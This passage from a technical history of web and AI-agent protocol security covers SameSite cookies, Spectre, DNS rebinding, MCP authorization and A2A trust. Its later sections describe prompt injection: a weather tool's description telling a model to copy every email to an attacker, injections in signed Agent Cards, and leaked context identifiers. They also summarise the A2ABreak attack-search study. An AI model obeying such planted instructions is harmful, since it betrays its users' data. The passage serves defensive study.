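### Changing the default for cookies

Browser makers took the other route with cookies, whose ambient authority makes CSRF possible. A site can give a cookie a SameSite attribute to control whether the browser attaches it to requests that other sites cause:

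- `Strict` keeps the cookie off all of these requests.
- `Lax` allows the cookie only when the user moves to the site itself, normally by following a link.
- `None` allows it on all of them.

A "site" here is broader than an origin. It includes every host under a registered name such as `bank.example`, so a malicious page on one of the bank's own hosts can still send forged requests that carry the cookie.

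The idea for the `SameSite` cookie attribute dates from a 2014 IETF draft, and Chrome added the attribute as an opt-in in 2016. In 2019 West proposed that browsers treat cookies without the attribute as `Lax`. Sites that needed the old behaviour would have to ask for `None`, according to a discussion on the bug tracker for WebKit, Safari's engine. Some versions of Safari treated `None` as `Strict`, so the same setting could keep a site working in Chrome and break it in Safari.

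Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, a page by the open-source project behind Chrome, records how the new default reached users.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google tests the default on half the users of Chrome's early development versions |
| 4 February 2020 | Google releases Chrome 80, with the new default still off |
| Week of 17 February 2020 | Google begins turning it on for a small share of users |
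| 3 April 2020 | Google turns it off again |
| 14 July 2020 | Google resumes the rollout |
| 11 August 2020 | Google extends it to all users of Chrome 80 and later on its regular release channel |

Chromium's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) attributes the pause to the COVID-19 pandemic. PortSwigger's *Browser developer intends to renew its privacy efforts over the summer* reported that the change might break only a "very modest amount" of the web, but Google apparently didn't want to risk even that in April 2020.

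Some login services return the user to the original site by submitting a form, and `Lax` would remove that site's cookie from the request. Chrome therefore made an exception for cookies without the attribute that were no more than two minutes old. During those two minutes, an attacker could still use a forged form. Google called the exception temporary but gave no date for ending it.

Mozilla wanted to follow Chrome in making SameSite=Lax the default for cookies. In *Changes to SameSite Cookie Behavior*, it told developers that tests in pre-release versions of Firefox had broken some sites. One was Gov.uk, the British government's website (ITPro's *Gov.uk site among those broken by Firefox cookie changes*). Mozilla turned the default on in Firefox 96, in January 2022, and soon switched it off again. It later removed the default from Nightly, Firefox's daily test version, because it saw no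 point in continuing to break sites for testers (Mozilla's *Disable sameSite=lax by default on Nightly*).

Willison (2024) quoted Braun as saying that Mozilla had found it could not ship the default without the two-minute exception, and that the exception left many of the attacks possible. Mozilla preferred Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate set of cookies for each site the user visits. Bank content embedded in another site's page then cannot use the cookie from the bank's own tab. This does not help when a hostile page submits a form that takes the whole tab to the bank, because the bank is then the site the user is visiting.

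In Mozilla's record of the work, *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, an engineer confirmed that Firefox still treated unmarked cookies as `None` and that Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025. Apple, by contrast, adopted the `Lax` default in 2024. After a developer reported on the WebKit tracker that login cookies had stopped working in an app, an engineer described the new default as "an intentional change" in iOS 18 and macOS Sequoia.

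The IESG (2025), which approves the IETF's standards, accepted the revised cookie specification on 2 December 2025, more than five years after Chrome's change. Developers still cannot rely on the default, because Firefox treats a cookie with no `SameSite` attribute differently. `Lax` also does not stop one of the oldest CSRF attacks. In the case Zope's developers described, a browser using `Lax` would still send the cookie if the server accepted the delete command through an ordinary link.

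### Spectre and the boundary inside a process

The SameSite change dealt with requests that browsers had always allowed. Scripts could also get around the rule against reading other sites' data by exploiting Spectre, a processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Browsers often kept pages from different sites in one process, a running program with its own area of memory. The browser checked each attempt by a script to read data, but a script using Spectre could learn what was in memory without passing the check.

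Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and running ahead. A script could exploit this as follows:

1. It reads valid positions in a list many times, until the processor expects the check on the position to succeed.
2. It asks for a position far outside the list, where another site's data is stored. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads a secret byte.
3. While still running ahead, the processor uses the byte's value to choose which of 256 places in memory to load into its cache, a small store of recently used data.
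4. The processor finds that the check failed and discards the result, but the data it loaded stays in the cache.
5. The script measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the byte.

Browser makers first made their clocks less precise and disabled `SharedArrayBuffer`, a feature that scripts could use to build an accurate clock. This only slowed the attack down. Site isolation was a more lasting solution and required no changes from websites. It puts pages from different sites in separate processes, so another site's data is no longer in the memory a script can reach. Google had been working on it for years and turned it on for nearly all desktop Chrome users in mid-2018, which increased memory use by about 10–13%. Firefox did the same for desktop users in late 2021.

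Apple was slower to separate sites into different processes. In 2023 researchers showed that a page in Safari could open another site's page in the same process and read data from it.

Chrome separated processes by site instead of by origin partly because of `document.domain`, a 1990s property that lets two hosts of one company share data. Pages that might use it had to stay in the same process. HTTP Archive found that fewer than 0.5% of websites set the property, and only 0.0008% of desktop pages gained access to another origin through it. Weichselbaum cites the property's removal as an example of the "ideal case", a new default that protects every site.

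Site isolation has a gap because a page can still load images and scripts from other sites into its own process. Chrome blocks some kinds of files that pages don't normally embed, but it cannot determine whether a particular image is private. Browser makers therefore introduced headers that let sites control this loading themselves. The table shows how sites used these headers in 2025, with mobile pages in the last column.

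| Header | What it controls | Share of sites sending it | How they set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy | Which other sites may load this file | About 2.25% | 80.5% allow every site |
| Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy | Whether other sites' windows can keep a link to this page | About 2% | 61.6% use the strictest setting |
| Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy | Whether the page may load other sites' files without their permission | Almost 0.75% | 86.5% turn the protection off |

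Only about 7% of the sites sending the last header, or roughly 0.05% of all sites, used one of the two settings that protect the page. Browser makers had given sites an incentive to use it by restoring `SharedArrayBuffer` only to pages that set both the opener and embedder policies. Most sites did not need that feature, so the incentive gave them little reason to act.

### DNS rebinding and the local network

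Site isolation also cannot help when the browser wrongly treats two servers as one origin. An origin contains a host name, but the browser connects to a numerical address, which it looks up through the Domain Name System (DNS). Whoever owns a name can change its address at any time. In DNS rebinding, an attacker uses this to reach a device on the victim's home or office network:

1. The victim opens `http://evil.example`. The attacker's DNS server gives the address of the attacker's web server and tells the browser to remember it for only a few seconds.
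2. The page loads, and its script waits.
3. The script requests another page from `http://evil.example`. The browser looks up the name again, and this time the attacker's DNS server returns `192.168.1.1`, the address of the victim's router.
4. The scheme, host and port are unchanged, so the browser lets the script read the router's reply.

Researchers at Princeton had described this trick in 1996. A Stanford team that included Jackson and Barth estimated in 2007 that an attacker could use it to temporarily hijack 100,000 internet addresses for less than $100 in advertising. Dutta raised a version of it as an objection to CORS in 2008.

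A device can defend itself by checking the Host header, which still contains `evil.example`. Encryption also works, because the router cannot produce a valid certificate for the attacker's name. But manufacturers have to build in these defences, and many routers and printers have neither. Browsers tried remembering the first address for longer, but this was unreliable and could break sites that changed servers for legitimate reasons.

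A more general solution is for the browser to check the IP address it connects to. By 2016 West had drafted rules, which later became Private Network Access, to stop public websites from reaching private networks without permission. In September 2021, Chrome 94 began blocking requests to private addresses from unencrypted public pages. This stopped the usual form of DNS rebinding in Chrome, since the attack needs an unencrypted page, though Google temporarily exempted some sites.

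Encrypted pages could still send forged requests directly to a router. Google planned to have Chrome send the device a preflight request first, the method that had made CORS safe for old servers. But old printers and routers could not answer preflights correctly, so requiring a correct answer would have broken legitimate pages used to set them up. From 2022 Chrome sent the preflights but only warned developers when they failed. Google put the plan on hold in 2024.

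Its replacement, Local Network Access, requires the user's permission instead. Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome has shown a prompt when a public website tries to contact a device on the local network or a program on the user's own computer. Only encrypted pages can request access. Mozilla was testing a similar restriction in Firefox by then. The devices no longer need updating, but users have to judge whether a website has a good reason to contact a printer, for example, and people had already understood such questions poorly with Netscape's signed scripts.

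### Do defaults spread while opt-ins stall?

Report URI concludes from ten years of data that protections improve steadily when infrastructure companies can switch them on by default, and lag when each site has to configure them. Its leading example is HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. In the company's daily survey, the number of sites using HTTPS rose from 62,043 in 2015 to 658,038 in June 2026, which was 80.3% of the sites that responded. HTTP Archive found HTTPS on 97.3% of mobile home pages in 2025. Report URI's figure is lower partly because it counts only sites that redirect visitors to the encrypted version.

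Browser makers could not switch HTTPS on by themselves, however, because each site needs a certificate, which its owner once had to buy and renew by hand. HTTPS started as an opt-in and spread after a few organisations did most of the work for sites. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates free and automatically, now supplies about 53% of sites. Hosting companies took over much of the installation, and browsers began trying the encrypted address first and warning users about unencrypted pages.

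Firefox's experience with SameSite is a counterexample. Mozilla controlled the default and had already written the code, but the change broke sites whose developers had done nothing to cause it, and users could avoid the problem by switching browsers. Google faced the same difficulty, but it had far more users, which gave sites a stronger reason to adapt. It also accepted an exception that weakened the protection. A default can spread quickly if existing sites keep working, as they did with site isolation. Otherwise, its success depends on how much disruption the browser maker can tolerate.

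Some opt-in protections are also widely used. Nearly half of sites in HTTP Archive's survey sent `X-Content-Type-Options`, a header that tells browsers not to guess a file's type. It has only one valid setting, so an administrator can often add it to a whole server without studying the pages. CSP is much harder to use because someone has to know which scripts belong on each page, and browser makers cannot build that knowledge into a default.

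## 2024–2026: How the Model Context Protocol acquired its security rules

Browsers applied the same-origin policy for about sixteen years before the IETF defined an origin. MCP had a written specification from the start, and its maintainers published four revisions over the next 21 months. Much of their security work went into authorization, the rules a server follows to decide whose data a client may use.

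| Release | Main change to authorization | Problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules yet | MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Remote servers needed a way to get a user's permission |
| 18 June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, and tokens for one named MCP server | Running a login system for every MCP server was a burden, and malicious servers could obtain tokens |
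| 25 November 2025 | Metadata documents as the preferred way for clients to identify themselves | Clients often connect to servers whose developers have never heard of them |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients check who issued an authorization response | An attacker's authorization server could obtain codes that an honest one had issued |

### From local programs to online accounts

The first release of the Model Context Protocol asked hosts to obtain users' consent but gave servers no way to check who was connecting. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace this omission to MCP's origins as a local tool. A host can start a local server and exchange messages with it without opening a network address. A remote server, however, has a web address that anyone can contact, and it may hold credentials for many people's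 accounts.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without revealing their password. The person logs in at an authorization server, which issues the application an access token to send with its requests.

In the March version, a client looked for the authorization server's details at the MCP server's own address, so in effect every MCP server had to be an authorization server too. Developers complained about the extra work. In *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, Parecki (2025) proposed that the MCP server instead publish a short document naming the authorization server it trusts. Parecki, who worked at the identity company Okta, had helped revive a draft standard for such documents. The IETF published that standard on 23 April 2025, and MCP adopted it eight weeks later.

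Authorization is still optional. A remote server that supports it should follow MCP's rules, but a developer can put a server online that accepts requests from anyone.

### How a client gets a token

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant whose user asks for a document from the company's file store. Suppose the file store is at `https://files.example/mcp` and the company's authorization server is at `https://login.example`. Under the July 2026 rules, set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant gets access as follows:

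1. It requests the document without a token. The file store refuses and supplies the address of its metadata.
2. The metadata names `https://login.example` as the authorization server.
3. The assistant fetches the authorization server's own metadata. It checks that the issuer named there is exactly `https://login.example` and records the name.
4. It generates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a hash of the secret, the assistant's ID and the file store's address.
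5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code and, preferably, its own issuer name.
6. The assistant compares this name with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, again naming the file store.
7. The authorization server returns an access token, which the assistant sends with every request to the file store.

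Someone who intercepts the code on its way back through the browser cannot exchange it for a token, because the exchange requires the secret and they have seen only its hash.

In steps 4 and 6, the assistant sends the file store's address, which binds the token to that one MCP server. Suppose the user also connects a malicious server, `games.example`, that relies on the same authorization server. If tokens worked everywhere, its operator could take the token the assistant sent and use it to read the user's files. Binding lets the file store reject that token because it was issued for `games.example`. This works only if the authorization server supports binding and the file store checks which server the token was issued for. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires MCP servers that use tokens to make this check. It also forbids a server to pass a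 client's token on to another service, which might accept it by mistake.

### What issuer validation prevents

A browser user usually knows which site they are logging in to. An MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the client mistake that server for another.

A mix-up attack can begin when a user connects a malicious MCP server whose authorization server is `https://evil.example`. When the assistant opens the browser there, the attacker redirects the browser to `https://login.example`. The user sees the company's real login page and approves the request. The code returns to the assistant, which still has `https://evil.example` on record as the authorization server and sends the code there. The assistant sends the secret too, so the hash gives no protection.

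The issuer name stops the attack because the issuer in the response is `https://login.example`, which does not match the assistant's record. The assistant must compare the names character by character, without filling in a missing port or otherwise changing them. A similar text comparison in Navigator was a quirk, but this one is deliberately strict, since an honest authorization server can easily use the same name each time.

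However, the July revision only recommends that authorization servers include the name. A client must reject a response without the name if the server has advertised that it includes one. Otherwise, the client proceeds, and an attacker can still exploit the mix-up. MCP's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future revision.

### Why metadata documents replaced dynamic registration

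An authorization server must also identify the application requesting access, so that it can show the user the application's name and send the authorization code to the right address. Developers using OAuth traditionally registered each application by hand. Manual registration does not suit MCP, because a user may connect an assistant to a server that did not exist when the assistant was released.

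The March 2025 revision recommended dynamic registration, in which the client automatically submits its name and return address and receives an ID. Anyone can register this way under any name. Parecki warned that companies would be reluctant to allow it on their main systems because it left no record of who had developed a client. Authorization servers also had to store an entry for every client that registered, even one that might be used only once.

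In *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, Carleton and Parecki (2025) proposed using a web address as the client's ID. For example, `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json` leads to a document that lists the application's name and its permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document, confirms that the ID inside matches the address, and sends authorization codes only to a listed return address. An attacker who copies the application's name cannot add an address to the list without control of `app.example.com`. The authorization server can also accept only clients whose IDs are on domains it trusts.

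The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol adopted this method, and the July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration. Carleton and Parecki acknowledged a weakness in the method. Desktop applications usually receive codes at a `localhost` address, which means the user's own computer, and any program running there can listen for them. A malicious program could present a well-known assistant's ID, and the user would see the assistant's real name on the approval page. Dynamic registration had the same problem.

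### A confused deputy with a consent cookie

Dynamic registration also helped to revive a problem much like the one that affected websites in 2000. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describe an attack on MCP servers that give clients access to another company's service. Suppose such a server connects to a photo service and uses the same ID there for all its clients:

1. A user approves the MCP server's access to their photos. The photo service stores a cookie in their browser so that it need not ask again.
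2. An attacker registers a client with the MCP server, giving `https://evil.example` as the return address, and sends the user a link.
3. The user opens the link. The photo service receives the cookie, skips the approval page and sends a code to the MCP server.
4. The MCP server creates a code of its own and sends it to `https://evil.example`. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the MCP server as the victim.

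The cookie shows that the user once approved the MCP server, but not that they approved this client. As in CSRF, the browser supplies the user's authority for a request that someone else designed. MCP's maintainers now require these servers to ask the user about each client before contacting the other service. They also require familiar web defences on the approval page, including CSRF protection and a header that stops other sites from displaying the page in a frame. If the server records approvals in a cookie, that cookie must use `SameSite=Lax`.

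### The stateless redesign

Before July 2026, a client first opened a session with a remote server. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client included in later requests. A company running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or let all the copies share a record of sessions. The July revision removed sessions, and each request now contains the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Any copy of the server can answer any request, which makes large services easier to run.

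Some servers still need to remember things between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that the server create an identifier, such as `basket_id`, and that the model include it in later tool calls. They consider this more useful than a hidden session because the model can pass the identifier from one tool to another.

It also creates a security problem for server developers, because the identifier is in the model's context and prompt injection might cause the model to disclose it. The security guidance therefore forbids servers to treat possession of an identifier as proof of who is calling, and recommends storing each one under the ID of the user who received it. By contrast, possession did give permission with Hardy's capabilities and the tokens that Close and Miller proposed for the web. A server without any login has no user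 ID to check, so it can only make its identifiers hard to guess and let them expire.

The revision also allows a server to ask the user for more information only while it is handling a request from the client, so every question relates to something the user or their agent started. Three older features are being phased out, including sampling, which lets a server ask the host's language model to generate text. Server developers who need a model should now arrange their own access to one.

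The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* introduced a policy for removing features. A feature must be deprecated for at least twelve months before the maintainers can remove it, so dynamic registration will remain in the protocol until at least late July 2027. New features must also have a test in a shared suite before the maintainers give them final approval. The policy should make upgrades easier for developers, but it will also keep weaker methods available for longer.

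### What the specification leaves to the host

None of these checks would stop the attack on the email assistant described at the start, because the messaging service would receive a valid token, issued for the right server with the user's approval. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, while an agent may later make hundreds of calls the user never imagined. That leaves the host to check whether a particular call is what the user wanted.

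Since MCP's first release, its specification has included a principle that hosts must get consent before running any tool, but this is not a formal requirement. Under the specification's conventions, words such as "MUST" set formal requirements only when capitalised, and the consent principles use a lower-case "must". The only capitalised instruction that follows is that developers "SHOULD" build consent into their applications, and it doesn't define what the user must see.

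The rules are firmer for installing a local server with one click, because this runs a program on the user's computer. The host must show the entire command and get the user's explicit approval. Otherwise an attacker could hide a second command after the first, such as one that uploads the user's private keys. The host should also run the server in a restricted environment, though this is only a recommendation.

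The host must also decide how much to trust tool descriptions. The first release did not yet warn that they might be false. Suppose a user connects a weather server and a mail server, and the weather tool's description tells the model to send a copy of every email to a certain address. The model reads all the descriptions together, so it may follow this instruction when it uses the mail tool, even if it never calls the weather tool.

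Padilla (2026) argues in *Exposed by Design* that poisoned descriptions have no direct counterpart in web security. Third-party scripts are a fairly close one, since a page that loads a script from another site gives that script the page's own authority. But a browser can identify a script as code, whereas a harmful instruction in a description is ordinary text in a field meant to influence the model.

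A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP's public registry, found that 8,900 of 21,643 servers had published more than one version by August 2026. Many of those updates were presumably harmless, but a host that asks for approval only once could miss a dangerous one.

It is unclear how often attackers use these methods. Padilla's review of earlier research found classifications and formal models of the attacks, but no data on how many deployed servers were affected. Padilla's own tests of 414 servers confirmed a related flaw that lets an attacker alter a server's prompt templates and override the model's instructions. The tests show that the weakness exists on real servers, but not how often a poisoned description succeeds.

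### A web page that could reach a local server

Local servers can also be open to attack from ordinary web pages. Some listen for HTTP requests on the user's computer, so a page can try to reach them through DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the local server as part of the attacker's site. DaleSeo (2026), in *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport*, reported such a flaw on 29 April 2026 in a Rust library for writing MCP servers. Before version 1.4.0, the library did not check the Host header. If someone using an affected server visited a malicious page, the page could list the server's tools and run any of them. The attack did not require prompt injection, because the page could call the tools without a language model.

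The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol required servers to check the Origin header on every connection to prevent DNS rebinding attacks, and the November revision specified that they must answer an invalid header with an error. In a rebinding attack, the header still contains the attacker's address, such as `http://evil.example`, so a server that accepts only known origins can refuse the request. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) keeps the rule and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same computer. That recommendation does not stop rebinding by itself, because the request comes from the victim's browser, which is on the same computer.

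Developers have applied the protection in different ways. One Go library checks the Host header automatically when a request arrives through `localhost`, unless the developer turns the check off, so it can protect every server built with it. The security company Rapid7 describes a server that added a setting for permitted hosts to its existing one for permitted origins. Both settings allow any value by default, and the server only displays a warning when it starts, because its developers did not want to break existing installations. The same compromise left many web protections unused.

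### Sandboxed frames in MCP Apps

MCP Apps, an official extension in the July 2026 release, lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or chart, for the host to show in a conversation. The page contains code from the server's developer, so the host displays it in a sandboxed frame, a browser feature similar to the frames Hickson wanted to build on in 2007. Unless the host relaxes the restrictions, the browser treats the frame as a separate origin, so its scripts cannot read the host's page.

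The server must declare its page templates in advance so the host can inspect them. If the user clicks a button that runs a tool, the page sends a message to the host, which can apply the same consent and logging as for any other tool call. Browser rules work well here because the frame contains ordinary web code, but they do not restrict the text that the same server returns to the model.

A malicious MCP server can give a `javascript:` address in place of its login page, and a host that opens it without checking it will run the attacker's code with the host's authority. MCP's security guidance requires hosts to reject such addresses. It also recommends a Content Security Policy for hosts that run in a browser, so that the browser can still block the code if the first check fails. The suggested policy allows only the host's own script files, or uses nonces if the page needs inline scripts.

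### How deployed servers compare with the rules

Zhou and colleagues searched two databases of internet-connected systems and found 28,715 possible remote MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 gave a valid reply.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row overstates the immediate danger. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which its operators had intended for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

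They then tested the OAuth systems of 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers, which supports the decision to replace it. The 119 were not a random sample, because the researchers chose only servers with dynamic registration and could not test 316 that had strict company access controls. The percentages may therefore not hold for all 2,428 OAuth servers, but the results show that many developers found OAuth hard to implement safely.

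Padilla reports that 91.8% of the servers audited in July 2026 lacked OAuth, though some may have used fixed keys for authentication instead. Zhou and colleagues' larger census found that 69.55% lacked OAuth. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, and interprets this as evidence that developers deploy servers without a security review. But many may have been short-lived experiments, like those Zhou and colleagues found.

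Developers have also been slow to adopt newer versions of the protocol. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and found that only 27.9% of client-side projects had adopted the connection method introduced that March. The method it replaced was still widely used.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Download counts do not show which rules servers follow. Both security measurements of live servers took place before developers had much chance to adopt the July revision, which was still current in September according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. WorkOS added that many developers still omitted two requirements dating from June 2025: naming the intended server when requesting a token,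 and checking that name when the token arrives.

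## 2025–2026: Trust between agents in the Agent2Agent protocol

MCP's authorization rules cover a single connection between a client and a server. A2A lets an agent hand work to a second agent, which may hand part of it to a third, often at another company. Even if every connection in this chain is authenticated, the last service may have no information about which person it is acting for.

### From announcement to version 1.0

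Google announced A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partner organisations. Version 0.2 standardised authentication in May, when Microsoft, SAP and Zoom joined, according to Smith's *Google Advances Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol, Gains Microsoft and SAP Backing* (2025). In July, version 0.3 let providers sign their Agent Cards, and in August IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A.

The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. It specified exactly how to sign a card and check the signature, but it changed the message format, so software written for 0.3 could not read the new messages without an update. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, notes that the JavaScript development kit took another four months to catch up.

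It is hard to tell how many companies use A2A, because the published total counts supporters instead of working agents. Google Cloud claimed support from over 150 organisations when it released version 0.3. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gave the same figure in April 2026, and so did the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) in August. The published total therefore hardly changed in a year.

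Named products are better evidence of adoption. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants so people can start messages and calls through them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers run A2A agents on their cloud platforms. These examples come from the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes the protocol, and they don't include the number of users or tasks. MCP was probably ahead of A2A in October 2025, when *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, described MCP as the leader in adoption.

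### One task from card to result

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as "standard enterprise applications" and relies on ordinary web security. Suppose Alice asks her travel assistant to book a flight, and the assistant uses an airline's agent at `airline.example`:

1. The assistant downloads the Agent Card from `https://airline.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`.
2. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for tasks and the accepted login methods. The assistant chooses this agent because the card advertises flight booking.
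3. The assistant gets a credential, such as an OAuth token, by some means outside A2A. It attaches the credential to every request, and the airline's server must check it each time.
4. The assistant sends the message "Book me a flight". The server creates a task with its own ID, sets it to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and asks where Alice is flying from and to.
5. The assistant replies with the cities and the same task ID.
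6. The agent finishes the task and returns the itinerary as an artifact.

| Stage | What the software can verify | What the assistant has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the card | The card came from a server that controls `airline.example` | The agent has the skills it advertises |
| Authentication | The assistant holds a valid credential | The airline will handle that credential carefully |
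| Carrying out the task | The assistant may access this task | What the agent does with Alice's data, and who else receives it |
| Returning the result | The reply came from the server the assistant contacted | The booking exists and matches the request |

Even the first check is partly optional. The specification requires encrypted connections in production but only recommends that clients verify the server's certificate.

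### What a signed card proves

A certificate identifies the server that delivered a card. If the assistant gets the airline's card from a catalogue of agents, the certificate identifies the catalogue, not the airline. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, explains that a signature stays with the card, so the assistant can still check it after someone has stored the card or passed it on.

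To sign a card, the airline first puts its JSON into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. It then signs the result with a private key. The assistant puts its copy into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker has copied the card and changed only the address where tasks are sent, the check fails.

But the attacker can remove the airline's signature and add a new one. The signature may include a web address where clients can download the public key. If the attacker supplies their own address, the assistant downloads the attacker's key and the check succeeds. The signature therefore protects Alice only if the assistant can reliably tell which key belongs to the airline. The A2A specification allows clients to keep a list of trusted keys but doesn't require it.

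Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) described signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare more carefully says that a signature protects the card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Netscape's signed scripts had a similar limit.

A correctly signed Agent Card can still be dishonest or harmful. Its descriptions and example requests go into the client model's context, so a malicious provider can put a prompt injection in them, as with a poisoned MCP tool description. Signing is also optional, and the specification only recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card.

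### Why a remote agent is harder to supervise than a tool

An MCP weather tool might accept only a city, so the host can check that it sends nothing else. A remote A2A agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps. It may ask for more information partway through, use tools unknown to the client, or bring in other agents. A2A's designers intended this and call it "opaque execution".

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these hidden peers with MCP servers, which it describes as being under the host's full control. This overstates the difference, because the operator of a remote MCP server can also copy whatever the server receives without the host noticing. However, a client usually gives a remote agent more information and is less able to predict what it will do.

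A company can monitor its own side of an exchange between agents. In *Empowering multi-agent apps with the open Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol* (2025), Microsoft promised content filtering and full audit logs for A2A calls on its platform. Such logs can show what a client sent to another company's agent, but not what that agent did with it.

### A2ABreak

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues published a search for attacks on A2A that would work even if every party obeyed all the requirements and recommendations and switched on every optional protection, including signed cards. They relied only on the text of version 1.0. Language models divided it into 929 short statements, of which 283 described how an exchange moves from one state to another. From these the system built a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, and a model searched the map for routes that would break one of A2A's security goals.

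Five runs produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and removed one duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented, leaving 11.

| Stage | Confirmed weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified claims about skills; unclear rules for trusting signing keys |
| Starting a task | Access to another client's conversation |
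| Carrying out the task | Updates that continue after access ends; no integrity check on parts of a result; conflicts between simultaneous requests; unverified addresses for notifications |
| Pausing for input or permission | Requests that gain wider permissions; loss of the user's identity; agents that wait for each other in a circle; no time limit on a pause |

The conversation weakness involves the `contextId`, which groups related tasks so that an agent can remember what came before. Suppose Alice's assistant has discussed her trip and her spending approvals in one context. If another properly logged-in client learns the ID and starts a task in that context, the agent may answer using Alice's conversation, and the intruder's messages may influence her later tasks.

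The A2A specification has detailed rules about who may see a task but none specifically about who may join a context. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that nothing prevents the attack. This is debatable because a general rule requires servers to limit access to "tasks and other resources", and a careful developer might well apply it to contexts. The attacker also has to obtain the context's ID, which is a long random string in the specification's examples. An explicit rule would still be better, and MCP already has a similar one for the identifiers its servers create.

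The weakness in agents' claims about their skills is harder to dispute. A dishonest agent could advertise tax advice, receive someone's financial records and return invented figures without causing a protocol error. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties vouch for agents' skills, though they accept that this would not guarantee how an agent behaves on a particular task.

The paper reports a precision of 73.3%, which means that 11 of the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automated check were real weaknesses. Its other headline figure is an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that the system found. At that precision, an F1 score of 84.6% requires a recall of 100%. Nobody has an independent list of A2A's weaknesses, so the F1 score cannot show how many the system missed.

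The map seems to have helped. Given the specification without it, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same verification. The researchers also used formal models of three weaknesses to confirm that the attacks were possible under the rules and that the proposed fixes would stop them. They did not attack running agents, some of which may have stricter checks than the specification demands, while others may not even meet its requirements.

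Lotfi and colleagues considered the conversation access and the loss of the user's identity the two most severe weaknesses, and reported both to A2A's maintainers. The protocol's steering committee responded and was working with the researchers on the specification, but the paper gives no details of the reply.

### A comparison of four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) compares A2A with MCP and two less established protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents agree on their own message formats through shared documents. ANP gives agents identities they can prove without a central authority.

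The researchers chose twelve weaknesses, four each from setting up, operating and updating a system. For each protocol, they rated each weakness's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two numbers. A likely weakness with a moderate impact scored 3 × 2 = 6, which counted as high risk. The ratings are judgements about the protocols' designs, because too few public deployments existed to provide data on real incidents.

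Anbiaee and colleagues criticised A2A for not requiring strict expiry times on tokens used in sensitive operations, and for allowing tokens to grant more access than a task needs. Someone who stole a token for booking one flight might be able to use it weeks later, perhaps to cancel other flights. Companies can avoid this by issuing short-lived, narrow tokens, but A2A doesn't require them to.

Researchers who compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP considered setup the most important phase for all four protocols, because later checks depend on the identities established then. Agora's designers assumed that agents would cooperate and described no attackers. Most published security research covers MCP and A2A, so a shorter list of known problems in Agora or ANP is not evidence that either is safer.

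### A chain of three connections

Suppose Alice authorizes her assistant, agent A, to plan a trip. Agent A asks a travel agency's agent, B, to find a flight that fits her schedule. Agent B then calls a tool that reads her calendar at `calendar.example`.
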